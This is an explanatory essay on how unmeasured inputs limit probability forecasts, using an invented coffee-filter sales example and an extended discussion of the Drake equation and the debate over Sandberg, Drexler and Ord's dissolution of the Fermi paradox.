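# Forecasts built on unmeasured premises: how unknown inputs limit a probability estimate and when the estimate is still useful

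## What does a forecast take for granted?

A forecast is a statement about something nobody has observed yet. A quantitative forecast gives a number, such as how many units a company will sell, what share of the vote a candidate will win, or how likely a disaster is this century. The forecaster calculates that number with a model, which is a formula or procedure that turns inputs into an output. Statisticians can estimate some inputs from data, but nobody has ever measured the others, so the forecaster fills them in by judgement. The margin of error usually covers only uncertainty in the inputs estimated from data.

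Some well-known estimates rest on unmeasured premises. Astronomers have used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy might be communicating. Physicists have estimated the chance that a particle collider could set off a catastrophe, and researchers now publish probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause one. Election pollsters report margins of error that leave out several of the ways a poll can go wrong. People have long disputed how far to trust such figures, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few terms from statistics.

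*Premise* is the most general of these terms and means anything a forecaster assumes in order to reach a probability estimate. It can be a value, a causal link or the form of the model. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) summarizes the logic of empirical inference as "assumptions + data → conclusions" and adds that data alone do not suffice.

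### An invented forecast

Suppose a company wants to know how many reusable coffee filters it will sell next year in a country where one million households own a coffee machine. It has never sold one before. It asks a random sample of 1,000 of those households whether they would buy the filter, and 200 of them, or 20%, answer yes. People who say they would buy something often don't, and the company has no record that would show how many do. The marketing director settles on 30%. The company then multiplies:

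1,000,000 households × 20% who say yes × 30% of those who go on to buy = 60,000 filters

The 60,000 is a *point estimate*, a single best guess with no statement of its uncertainty. The two percentages are *parameters*, quantities that the model needs as inputs. The company estimated one from data and guessed the other. The multiplication is also a premise, though it is easier to overlook. It gives the right answer only if each buyer takes one filter and nobody who said no changes their mind, and it doesn't account for a cheaper rival that might appear in March.

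Many users of forecasts want a single figure. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target because a range is too awkward to work with. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and risks unsold goods or lost sales whether or not the forecast mentions them.

### What a bigger survey does and does not fix

*Sampling error* comes from observing a random sample instead of the whole population. Another 1,000 households would have given a slightly different share, perhaps 19% or 21.5%. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this error. For a share p in a sample of n, it is √(p(1−p)/n), which here comes to about 1.3 percentage points. The margin of error that newspapers print is 1.96 times the standard error, so the company can report 20% plus or minus 2.5 points. The same multiplication then gives sales of roughly 53,000 to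 67,000.

If the company surveys 10,000 households instead, n grows tenfold and the margin of error shrinks by a factor of the square root of ten, a little over three. The margin on the survey share falls to 0.8 points and the sales range narrows to about 58,000 to 62,000, which makes the forecast look much better.

Suppose the director, when pressed, says her 30% could be anything from 10% to 50%. Sales could then be anywhere from 20,000 to 100,000, and more interviews about intentions will not narrow that range, because they do not observe purchases. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the values of the inputs, with the form of the model taken as given. The medical modelling glossary in *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* (Porgo, Norris and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to measurement error or to "an absence of evidence". The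 survey share has measurement error, but the director's guess has the more serious problem of an absence of evidence.

*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the model itself rather than the values that go into it. The model may have the wrong form, leave something out, or rest on false assumptions. Suppose every two buyers persuade one more household to buy, and those new buyers do the same. Sales become 60,000 + 30,000 + 15,000 and so on, which adds up to 120,000. The original formula has no term for word of mouth, so it would predict only 60,000, half the correct total, even if the survey and the director's percentage were exactly right.

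| Source of doubt | Sales forecast after 1,000 answers | After 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the 20% | 53,000 to 67,000 | 58,000 to 62,000 |
| The guessed 30%, if it could be 10% to 50% | 20,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| Word of mouth, left out of the formula | 120,000 instead of 60,000 | 120,000 instead of 60,000 |

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) illustrates the same layers with a simpler example, an urn of coloured balls. Someone who knows exactly what share of the balls is red still cannot say which ball will come out next, because the draw is random. Someone who has only estimated the share is also uncertain about a parameter. But if nobody stirs the urn between draws, no value of the share makes the forecast right, because the model is the wrong kind. Energy modellers also distinguish uncertainty about parameters from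 uncertainty about the model. *The state of macro-energy systems research* (2023) treats the cost of a solar panel as a parametric uncertainty and the form of the function that represents people's preferences as a structural one.

The border between parameter and structural uncertainty shifts with how a modeller writes the formula. Once the company adds a term for word of mouth, its doubt about the strength of that effect becomes parameter uncertainty. The old formula had implicitly set the effect to zero. Both word of mouth and the director's percentage are *unmeasured factors*, influences on the outcome for which there are no direct data. The old formula included a guess for the director's percentage but left out word of mouth. A modeller can't include a factor that nobody has thought of, so some structural uncertainty always remains.

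Surveys also rest on a structural premise about the people who don't respond. To get 1,000 answers, the company may have had to knock on 2,500 doors, and when it reports 20%, it assumes that the 1,500 households that didn't respond resemble the ones that did. A sample ten times as large would include ten times as many households that didn't respond. Manski calls this an *identification problem*. Statistical imprecision vanishes as the sample grows without limit, but only better data can solve an identification problem. The UK's national statistics office, the ONS, classes refusals and inaccurate answers in official surveys as "non-sampling errors", which would persist even if interviewers reached the entire population.

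### Why a guess is not a small sample

Up to a point, measurement scientists treat a range like the director's as one more margin of error. *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the American standards laboratory NIST, sorts each component of uncertainty by how it was evaluated. Type A components are evaluated by statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B components by any other means. Both are expressed as a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For an input known only by its lower and upper limits, NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty* recommends treating every value between them as equally probable, which gives a standard deviation of half the width divided by √3. The director's range of 10% to 50% yields 11.5 percentage points. That figure can go into the same calculation as the survey's 1.3, which is why a guessed input counts as parameter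 uncertainty.

More interviews would reduce the 1.3 points, which follow from the mathematics of random sampling, but not the 11.5 points, which come from two limits that the director chose. If she chose badly, nothing in the calculation will show it. However, NIST also warns that a statistical evaluation from limited data is not necessarily more reliable than a well-founded judgement.

How much errors cancel depends on whether they are independent. Errors are *independent* when knowing the size and direction of one doesn't help you predict another, and *correlated* when they tend to go wrong together. Imagine the company splits the country into ten regions, forecasts 6,000 sales in each, and is typically off by 2,000 per region. If the ten errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, and the national total will typically be off by about 6,300 (2,000 times the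 square root of ten). If one over-optimistic director made all ten forecasts and each is 2,000 too high, the total will be 20,000 too high.

The combined size of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error contributes the most. In the filter forecast, the inputs multiply, so the errors to combine are percentages of each input. They are about 6% for the survey share and 38% for the guess, which combine to 39.0%. If the company pays for 9,000 more interviews, bringing the total to 10,000, the survey error falls to 2%, but the combined error falls by only half a percentage point, to 38.5%.

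For some unmeasured factors, forecasters can't give even a range as narrow as the director's, so they estimate in *orders of magnitude*. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 and 1,000,000 are two orders of magnitude apart. An estimate good to within an order of magnitude may be as much as ten times too high or too low.

### What the percentages mean

If the director says there is a 70% chance of selling more than 40,000 filters, she is stating a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. She cannot mean that 70% of such launches turn out that way, since this launch will happen once. The other common reading of probability is long-run frequency, as when a fair die rolled many times lands on six about one time in six. Philosophers have long argued about whether one reading reduces to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*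 (2002) distinguishes a person's degree of confidence from a physical concept that holds whatever anyone thinks, such as the chance that a radium atom decays. Frequency is one account of the physical concept.

The difference affects how to read a 95% interval. The company's interval for the survey share runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. Strictly, the 95% describes the method. If the company drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 19 in 20 of those intervals would contain the true share. Most people read the 95% as a credence that this particular interval contains the true share. The ONS guide gives both readings in consecutive sentences, first as a share of samples and then as "a 95% chance" that the true value lies inside. Moving from the first reading to the second requires an assumption about what it was reasonable to believe before the survey.

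Either way, the interval accounts for very little of the uncertainty. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, takes its injury estimates from a large household survey, and its *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* warns that the intervals "reflect sampling variability only". Chatfield distinguishes a *confidence interval*, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the share of households that would say yes, from a *prediction interval*, which is for a future value such as next year's sales. The company's range of 53,000 to 67,000 is a confidence interval for one input, multiplied by a guess and presented as if it were a prediction interval for sales.

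A forecaster's track record can show whether her percentages are trustworthy. In Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, 75% of her 75% intervals for the day's top temperature in Denver should contain the actual top temperature. The share that do is the *coverage* of her intervals. Chatfield reports that 95% intervals typically contain the actual value less than 95% of the time.

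Calibration is a modest standard. Dawid points out that someone who gives the long-term average chance of rain every day would meet it, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. Checking calibration also requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get one a day, and experienced ones are well calibrated on the whole. A company that launches one product a year needs decades to find out whether its forecasts are calibrated, and an event that has never happened provides no outcomes to check.

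### The dispute

Some argue that a conclusion resting on unknown inputs is no better than those inputs. In a Caltech lecture, *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) objected that the Drake equation can only be solved by filling it in with guesses, so the answer can be anywhere from billions to zero. "An expression that can mean anything means nothing," he said. On this view, the arithmetic does harm because it makes an opinion look like a measurement. Health economists have a milder form of this worry, and *It's Not the Model, It's the Way You Use It* mentions "garbage in, garbage out" alongside a warning about "pseudo-certainty".

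The other side replies that a very uncertain estimate can still answer a useful question. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* (2024) acknowledges that a model may be far too imprecise to predict how much a given health measure would cut infections, but still be good enough to answer "will this be big or small?" The health-economics commentary adds that inputs which experts supply openly can expose the extent of the uncertainty, since other people can contest and update them. This side often defends a *bounded estimate*, which gives a lower and an upper limit without claiming where between them the truth lies.

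The coffee filter example illustrates the disagreement between the two camps. If the company breaks even at 15,000 filters, it can go ahead without knowing whether it will sell 20,000 or 100,000, because even the bottom of the survey's margin combined with the director's lowest figure gives sales of 17,500. If it breaks even at 50,000, the same range doesn't settle whether to go ahead. A sceptic would question the favourable case too, asking how the director knows that the share of buyers cannot be 5%, and what happens to the 17,500 if the cheaper rival does appear in March.

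## Can a conclusion be more reliable than its inputs?

The sceptic who doubts the director's range is relying on the slogan that a conclusion is no more reliable than its inputs. Spelled out as an argument, it has four steps:

1. The forecast depends on every input.
2. At least one input is a guess that could be badly wrong.
3. The calculation passes an error in that input on to the forecast.
4. Nothing else in the calculation cancels the error.

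If all four hold, the forecast is at least as unreliable as its worst input. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point in 1785, writing in *Of Reasoning* that the evidence for the last conclusion in a chain of reasoning "can be no greater than that of the weakest link". Whether he was right depends on what the calculation does with its inputs.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

The company could combine its survey error of 6% and its guessing error of 38% as percentages because both are fairly small. Percentages stop working for larger errors. An estimate that may be three times too high or too low can't carry a margin of plus or minus 200%, because sales can't be negative. Forecasters use logarithms instead, which turn multiplication into addition: the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the errors are independent, the variances of those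 logarithms add up too. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

Suppose "accurate to within a factor of k" means that the forecaster is 95% sure the truth lies between 1/k and k times her best guess. If she multiplies several such factors, the result is accurate to within a factor of K, where

(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln kₙ)²

This formula is exact if each factor is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell curve. A desk calculator is enough to apply it (Slob, 1994, *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*). The formula is often a fair approximation in other cases too. The University of Texas at Austin's *Lognormal Distribution* explains that a product of independent factors tends to be lognormal under fairly broad conditions, because its logarithm is a sum and sums tend towards the bell curve.

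The Drake equation multiplies seven factors. Suppose each is accurate to within a factor of 3 and their errors are independent. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the error in the logarithm of the product is √(7 × 1.10²) ≈ 2.91, which corresponds to a factor of about 18. The product is much less certain than any of its inputs, so the saying that a conclusion is only as reliable as its inputs is too generous for multiplication.

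If seven estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is off by a factor of 2,187 (3⁷) only if all seven are wrong in the same direction and to the full extent of their ranges. With independent errors, the chance that the truth is more than 2,187 times the best guess is about one in nine million. An analyst who enters a cautious value for every input therefore ends up with a far more cautious result than she probably intended.

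When the errors are partly correlated, as they might be if one optimist guessed all seven factors, the combined error falls between the two figures. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5 (where 0 means independent and 1 means they always move together), the combined error is about 335-fold.

Now suppose one of the seven factors is known only to within a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The product is then known to within a factor of about 1,660. Measuring the other six perfectly would reduce that only to 1,000. Narrowing the worst one from 1,000 to 100 would help much more, even with the other six unchanged.

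| The seven factors | Product accurate to within a factor of |
|---|---|
| All within 3, independent errors | 18 |
| All within 3, correlation of 0.5 | 335 |
| All within 3, every error at its limit in the same direction | 2,187 |
| Six within 3, one within 1,000 | 1,660 |
| Six exact, one within 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Six within 3, one within 100 | 207 |

### Where the slogan fails

Sums behave differently because the error in a total depends on the absolute size of each input's error. Suppose the company expects to spend €1,000,000 on a factory, give or take €10,000, and €2,000 on legal fees, which could turn out to be three times as high. The legal fees are by far the worst-known input, but they could add only €4,000 to the bill. Combining the two errors gives about €10,800, so the total is accurate to roughly 1%. The third step of the argument is technically true here, but the calculation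 passes on only a tiny error.

An average can be more reliable than any of the estimates that go into it. If seven independent estimates of the same quantity are each good to plus or minus 10, their average is good to plus or minus 10/√7, or about 3.8, because the errors partly cancel. Even a poor estimate can help if the forecaster gives it little weight. Combining an estimate good to plus or minus 10 with an independent one good to plus or minus 30 gives an error of 9.5 if the better one gets 90% of the weight. A simple average of the two would have an error of 15.8, which is worse than using the better estimate alone.

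Independence matters as much here as it did for products. Seven analysts who all read the same market report tend to make similar errors, so their average is closer in accuracy to a single estimate than to the average of seven independent ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average still has a typical error of 7.6, and adding more estimates of the same kind would never bring it below 7.1.

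The first step fails when the conclusion is coarser than the number it comes from. Suppose the best guess for the product of the seven inputs is 100, and we only need to know whether the true value is greater than 1. If each input is accurate to within a factor of 3, the chance that the true value is below 1 is about one in a thousand, so the answer is nearly certain even though no input is known well. If one of the inputs is accurate only to within a factor of 1,000, the chance rises to about one in nine. Both figures assume that the stated ranges are right, and a forecaster who chose them too narrowly will also be overconfident about the conclusion.

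Probability theory also covers premises that are either true or false, like those in Reid's chain. If a conclusion needs seven independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 48%, much lower than for any single step. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.) If the steps aren't independent, that chance may not be 48%, but a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) still sets a minimum for the conclusion's probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty (one minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Seven uncertainties of 10% add up to 70%, so the conclusion has at least a 30% chance of being true.

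A refined version of the theorem gives less weight to premises that the conclusion doesn't depend on individually. In one example, the filter will reach shops by Christmas if the factory opens on time and at least one of two supermarket chains stocks it. The factory has a 10 in 11 chance of opening on time, and each chain has a 9 in 11 chance of agreeing. The factory's uncertainty of 1/11 counts in full, but each chain's uncertainty of 2/11 counts by half because the other chain could take its place. The total is 3/11, so the filter has at least an 8 in 11 (73%) chance of reaching shops by Christmas. If the three events are independent, the chance is 88%, which is higher than either chain's 82% chance of agreeing.

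Later in the same essay, Reid also compared the evidence for everyday facts, such as the existence of Oliver Cromwell, to a rope of many slender filaments, none of which could bear the load alone. The American philosopher Charles Peirce made the same comparison with a cable, in a passage that is the starting point for Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*.

Several independent pieces of evidence can make a conclusion much more probable than any one of them would alone. Suppose someone thinks a conclusion is as likely as not, then finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Two more independent pieces of the same strength raise the odds to 27:1, or 96%. But if all three come from the same survey, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability stays at 75%. Reid likewise held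 that agreement among many witnesses is powerful when they had no chance to arrange their story beforehand.

### Finding the input that matters

One input can account for nearly all the uncertainty, so a forecaster with a limited budget needs to know which one. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* finds it by splitting the output's variance into shares. An input's *first-order index* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned its true value. Its *total-order index* also includes the input's part in *interactions*, which are effects that depend on the values of several inputs at once.

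In the filter forecast, the first-order index is 2.6% for the survey share and 97.0% for the director's guess. The remaining 0.4% of the variance comes from their interaction, since an error in the guess changes the sales forecast more when the survey share is high. The company could have calculated this breakdown before paying for 9,000 more interviews. For the seven factors with one accurate only to within a factor of 1,000, the variance of the logarithm splits similarly, with 87% from the worst factor and about 2% from each of the others. Rai and Krewski (1998) developed a general framework for such breakdowns in risk models that multiply their factors.

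Large models rarely allow an exact calculation, so analysts simulate. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, draw two separate batches of random values for all the inputs and run the model on both. For each input in turn, they replace its values in the first batch with those from the second and run the model again. Any change in the output must come from that input, acting alone or through interactions, and they use the average squared change to calculate its total-order index. This can require thousands of runs, which is impractical if a single run takes days.

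The indices are only as reliable as the ranges the forecaster supplies. If the director had claimed that her percentage was between 25% and 35%, its index would have dropped from 97% to about 70%, even though she knew no more than before. The analysis also can't assign a share to anything the model leaves out, such as word of mouth.

Analysts can account for doubts about a model's form by adding a switch that picks one version of the model at random in each run. Puy and colleagues did this for a formula that estimates how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate wheat. An early step calculates how much water a reference crop loses to the air. Scientists have about 50 equations for this step and don't agree on the best one, and two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. When a switch chose between those two, the range of results was much wider than with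 either equation alone, so an analyst who picked one would have missed that part of the uncertainty.

*Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) compared several sources of uncertainty in a microsimulation, a model that simulates individual people or households one by one. For models of a full population, decisions such as which data to estimate from appeared to matter more than the randomness within the simulation, which most analyses focus on.

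### Does adding detail help?

Adding an important factor that a model left out also adds parameters, and someone has to supply their values. Puy and colleagues studied how the spread of a model's results changes as the model grows, focusing on models that have no outcome data to check their results against.

They measured complexity in two ways, by the number of influential parameters (those with a total-order index above 5%) and by the number of parameters that have to interact at once to account for 99% of the variance. They first generated more than two million artificial models at random, and the spread of results tended to increase with both the number of parameters and the level of interaction. Extra parameters didn't necessarily widen the spread if they brought no higher-level interactions.

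The clearest of their real examples is a model of radioactive material leaking from a waste repository. The material passes through a protective buffer, then the surrounding rock, and reaches people who drink from a contaminated well or stream. As the model adds these stages, the number of influential parameters rises from one to two, then five, then six. The spread of results grows at every stage, most sharply between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, because the dose people eventually receive is too hard to predict.

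In a comparison of three COVID-19 models, adding vaccination to the simplest one hardly changed the spread of its results. The third model, which included several vaccination strategies, gave the most uncertain results, and its later projections varied too widely to show which strategy worked best or when to intervene.

*Mind the hubris* (2022) explains the effect with geometry. Each uncertain parameter is one dimension of a box that contains every possible combination of values. In the corners of the box, several parameters take extreme values at once. The corners of a square, outside the largest circle that fits inside it, take up 21% of the area. The corners of a cube, outside the largest sphere, take up 48% of the volume, and with ten dimensions the figure is above 99%. As the number of parameters grows, a larger share of the possible combinations therefore lies in the corners, where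 strong interactions between parameters can produce extreme results.

These findings concern the width of the range, though, and a wider range can be closer to the truth. Suppose the filter company adds a term for word of mouth and allows its strength to be anything from zero to one extra buyer for every two buyers. The range of 20,000 to 100,000 sales becomes 20,000 to 200,000. The narrower range would have missed the 120,000 sales in the earlier example. Puy and colleagues object to detailed models whose builders never work out how uncertain the results are, but they do not advise modellers to keep everything simple. In The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, they nonetheless put the burden of proof on modellers who believe that detail improves accuracy.

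Modellers can meet that burden in some fields where they can check forecasts against outcomes. *Optimal model complexity for terrestrial carbon cycle prediction* (Famiglietti, Smallman and colleagues, 2021) compares 16 models of how plants and soil exchange carbon with the air, with between 11 and 43 parameters. The researchers fitted each model at six sites around the world under 42 different assumptions about the available data, then compared its predictions with later measurements. Extra complexity improved the predictions only when the data were informative enough to pin down the parameters, for example when they included direct measurements of carbon exchange. Otherwise it could make predictions worse, and a model of intermediate complexity did best. Most global models are more complex than any of the 16, so the result may not apply directly to them.

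In fisheries research, the few studies that have tested models against field data also favour intermediate complexity, according to *Cost-benefit analysis of ecosystem modelling to support fisheries management* (2024). Added detail helped more reliably in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026), a study of models that predict river flow from rainfall. The researchers added physical processes one at a time across 15 river catchments, and predictions improved overall. Most of the gain usually came from the first addition, which let the rate of sideways drainage depend on how wet the soil is.

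Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for detailed models in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* They argue that a simple model built on a false assumption can't produce the right answer however much data it is given, and may show patterns that don't exist. In one of their examples, LEGO sets for older children appear more expensive, cheaper or no different in price depending on whether the analysis includes factors such as the number and weight of the pieces. They also describe *double descent*, in which prediction error rises as a model gains parameters, then falls again once the model has far more parameters than data points. In their illustration, the data come from a simple curve with a little noise, and a formula with about a thousand terms predicts the curve about as well as a formula of the correct form.

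Double descent requires data to fit, which a forecaster with unmeasured factors lacks. Dubova and colleagues also accept that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones. They cite predictions of whether offenders will commit further crimes, where they see little evidence that complex models beat models with a few important variables.

Both sides could agree that the number of parts in a model matters less than how many of them are uncertain. Dubova and colleagues contrast quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, with climate models. The theory has many components but makes extremely precise predictions because none of them are adjustable or in doubt. Climate models include many hypotheses that scientists still dispute, so a single model can be compatible with many outcomes. A company that adds word of mouth to its forecast without data on how buyers influence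 each other has the same problem as climate modellers, and far less data.

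## What goes wrong when best guesses stand in for unknown quantities?

Nobody has data on most of the seven factors in the Drake equation. The radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed the equation in 1961 to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = stars formed per year × share of stars with planets × habitable planets per system × share of those where life begins × share of those where intelligence evolves × share of those that become detectable × years for which they stay detectable

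The last column below gives the ranges from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), the best-known attempt to carry the uncertainty in every factor through to the answer.

| Factor | What observation tells us | Range in the 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | About two Suns' worth of mass a year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | Telescope surveys find many | 0.1 to 1 |
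| Habitable planets per system | Some evidence, but definitions differ | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share where life begins | One known case | Almost 0 to 1 |
| Share where intelligence evolves | One known case | 0.001 to 1 |
| Share that become detectable | One known case | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | Under a century so far, in one case | 100 to 10 billion |

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, say that only three of the Drake equation's seven factors can be observed, and even those are not settled. Neilson (2026), in *Indigenizing the Drake Equation*, puts the share of stars with planets at about 20%, while Sandberg and colleagues say that different methods are converging on nearly 100%. Estimates of the number of habitable planets per system range from less than one in a trillion to more than one, partly because researchers disagree about which requirements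 belong to that factor and which to the next. Neilson says we know only that the share of planets where life begins is above zero.

Crichton complained that an equation like Drake's can mean anything. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, replies that Drake meant it to guide thinking, not to be solved. Many people have solved it anyway, and their answers helped to create the Fermi paradox.

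### The Fermi paradox

The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy contains many civilisations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) explains the expectation. Planets are common, life appeared early on Earth, and the average rocky planet in the galaxy is about 7 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, other civilisations should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years on ours.

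Crawford also shows why the lack of radio signals is less puzzling than the lack of evidence that anyone has visited. Suppose one new civilisation arises in the galaxy every year and each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away, too far for our searches to have found it. But about ten billion would have arisen over the galaxy's history, and any of them might have visited the solar system or left something behind.

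Some people explain why we see no other civilisations by suggesting that they are hiding or that they destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues object that such an explanation has to hold almost without exception. If 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still be a large number.

### Why the average misleads

Sandberg and colleagues blame the Fermi paradox on point estimates. In their invented example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random from their full ranges, repeatedly, the galaxy was empty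 21.45% of the time.

The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But half of the random draws give fewer than about nine civilisations, and about 2% give more than 1,000.

If civilisations arise independently and the expected number is N, the chance that there are none is e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718. This is 100% when N is 0, 37% when N is 1, 5% when N is 3, and practically zero when N is 100. Suppose N is equally likely to be 1 or 199. The average is 100, and putting 100 into the formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The right answer is the average of e⁻¹ and e⁻¹⁹⁹, which is 18%. Replacing 199 with a million would raise the average N to about 500,000, but the chance of no civilisations would still be 18%.

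So the average of e⁻ᴺ can be vastly larger than e raised to minus the average N. This is an instance of *Jensen's inequality*, by which the average of the values on a curve that bends upwards, as this one does, is never less than the curve's value at the average. The optimistic scenarios determine the average number of civilisations, while the pessimistic ones determine the chance that there are none. *SSC Journal Club*, a Slate Star Codex blog post that welcomed the paper, gives an extreme example in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so an empty sky would not be surprising.

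Best guesses cause less error when the answer rises in proportion to each input. The filter company can multiply its average survey share by the director's average percentage and get the correct average sales, provided the two errors are independent. But the company would get the wrong answer if it used the same average to calculate the chance of selling almost nothing.

### The real equation

Sandberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Drake equation, starting with published estimates of N, which run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Of these, 64% are above 100, and anyone who took one of those at face value would be astonished to find the galaxy empty. The researchers then picked a published value at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1. About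 10% were below 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

The researchers treat the chance that N is below 1 as the chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty. This is an approximation, since an expected number of 1 still leaves a 37% chance of none. They found that it changed the answer by only about one percentage point, because N ranges over dozens of orders of magnitude and is rarely close to 1.

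For their second calculation, they chose the ranges themselves. Six factors got a *log-uniform* distribution, in which every order of magnitude within the range is equally probable. For the origin of life, they gave the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet a lognormal distribution with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so the 95% range runs from about 10⁻⁹⁸ to 10⁹⁸. Any rate well above one makes life on a planet nearly certain. Only about 2% of draws from this distribution put the share of habitable planets with life between 1% and 99%. In the rest, life begins on almost all of them or almost none.

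With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that N is below 1 is 52%, and the chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ is 38%. (Others have since applied the same method to the risk of catastrophe from AI.)

Those figures don't take into account that nobody has seen any aliens. Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule to include this, raising their credence in values of N that would make the silence likely and lowering it in the rest. The size of the change depends on which observation they use. If none of 1,000 stars examined has a civilisation, the 52% rises to 53%. If there is no civilisation within about 59 light-years, it rises to 57%. It rises to 66% given the absence of civilisations that use the energy of a whole galaxy, and to 99.6% given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

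The 99.6% is the least reliable figure. The researchers acknowledge that settlement fits awkwardly into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady state. When the modelling-software company Lumina rebuilt the whole model, its results were qualitatively fairly close to the other updates, but it could not reproduce even the shape of the settlement result.

### The case against

The most detailed objections come from Fodor, who argues in the 2020 online essay *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that the method favours low answers. Four of the seven factors are shares, which can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so widening their ranges mostly adds low values. He also points out that if scientists thought of a new way for life to begin, this could increase the uncertainty and so lower the estimate, even though a new way ought to make life more common.

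A reader commented on Fodor's essay that multiplying probabilities is not biased in itself, and that extra routes to life should be added together. The reader is right about the arithmetic, since a second route can only raise the chance that life begins. But Fodor's point about how people choose ranges still holds, because an analyst who responds to every new doubt by extending the bottom of a range will get a lower chance each time that we are not alone.

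His next objection is that the origin-of-life factor drives the result. When he gave it a log-uniform range taken from the literature, like the ranges for the other factors, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%. He concluded that the main result disappears. But the same calculation still gave a 50% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. His objection therefore undermines the claim about the universe while barely affecting the one about the galaxy.

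Fodor had to change several factors at once to bring the galaxy figure down. He allowed up to 100 habitable bodies per system by including moons, and he assumed that life begins on at least 1% of them. These and other changes gave a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and practically no chance that we are alone in the universe. He doesn't claim great confidence in his values, but he says they are as defensible as the originals.

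Sandberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, and still got a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰. They also raised the median rate at which life starts by ten orders of magnitude, with little effect. But both checks keep the enormous spread in that rate, so they show that the spread is enough to produce the result, which was Fodor's complaint.

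The calculation from published estimates doesn't use that spread, but it provides less independent support than it seems to. Fodor traced six of the lowest published values for life and intelligence and found that four did not match their sources and none rested on real scientific evidence. This problem affects the 30% less than the 10% for the observable universe, which depends on the extreme values.

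### Is the spread itself a guess?

Nobody has measured how uncertain scientists ought to be about the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that uncertainty from three quantities. The time available for life to start ranges over about three orders of magnitude, and the volume of suitable material ranges over at least 20. The rate per unit of volume and time is by far the most uncertain. To suggest how low the rate might be, they considered a protein finding its folded shape by random search, which could take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because they evolved to, and it is unclear whether anything similar could have happened before evolution began. Fodor thinks folding is the wrong guide, because unknown catalysts probably sped up early life's chemistry.

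Lumina also called the range implausibly large, and its rebuilt model shows that both the shape and the width of the distribution affect the result. The paper describes the rate both as a single lognormal quantity and as a product of three separate ones. Lumina got a 48% chance that N is below 1 with the first version and 84% with the second.

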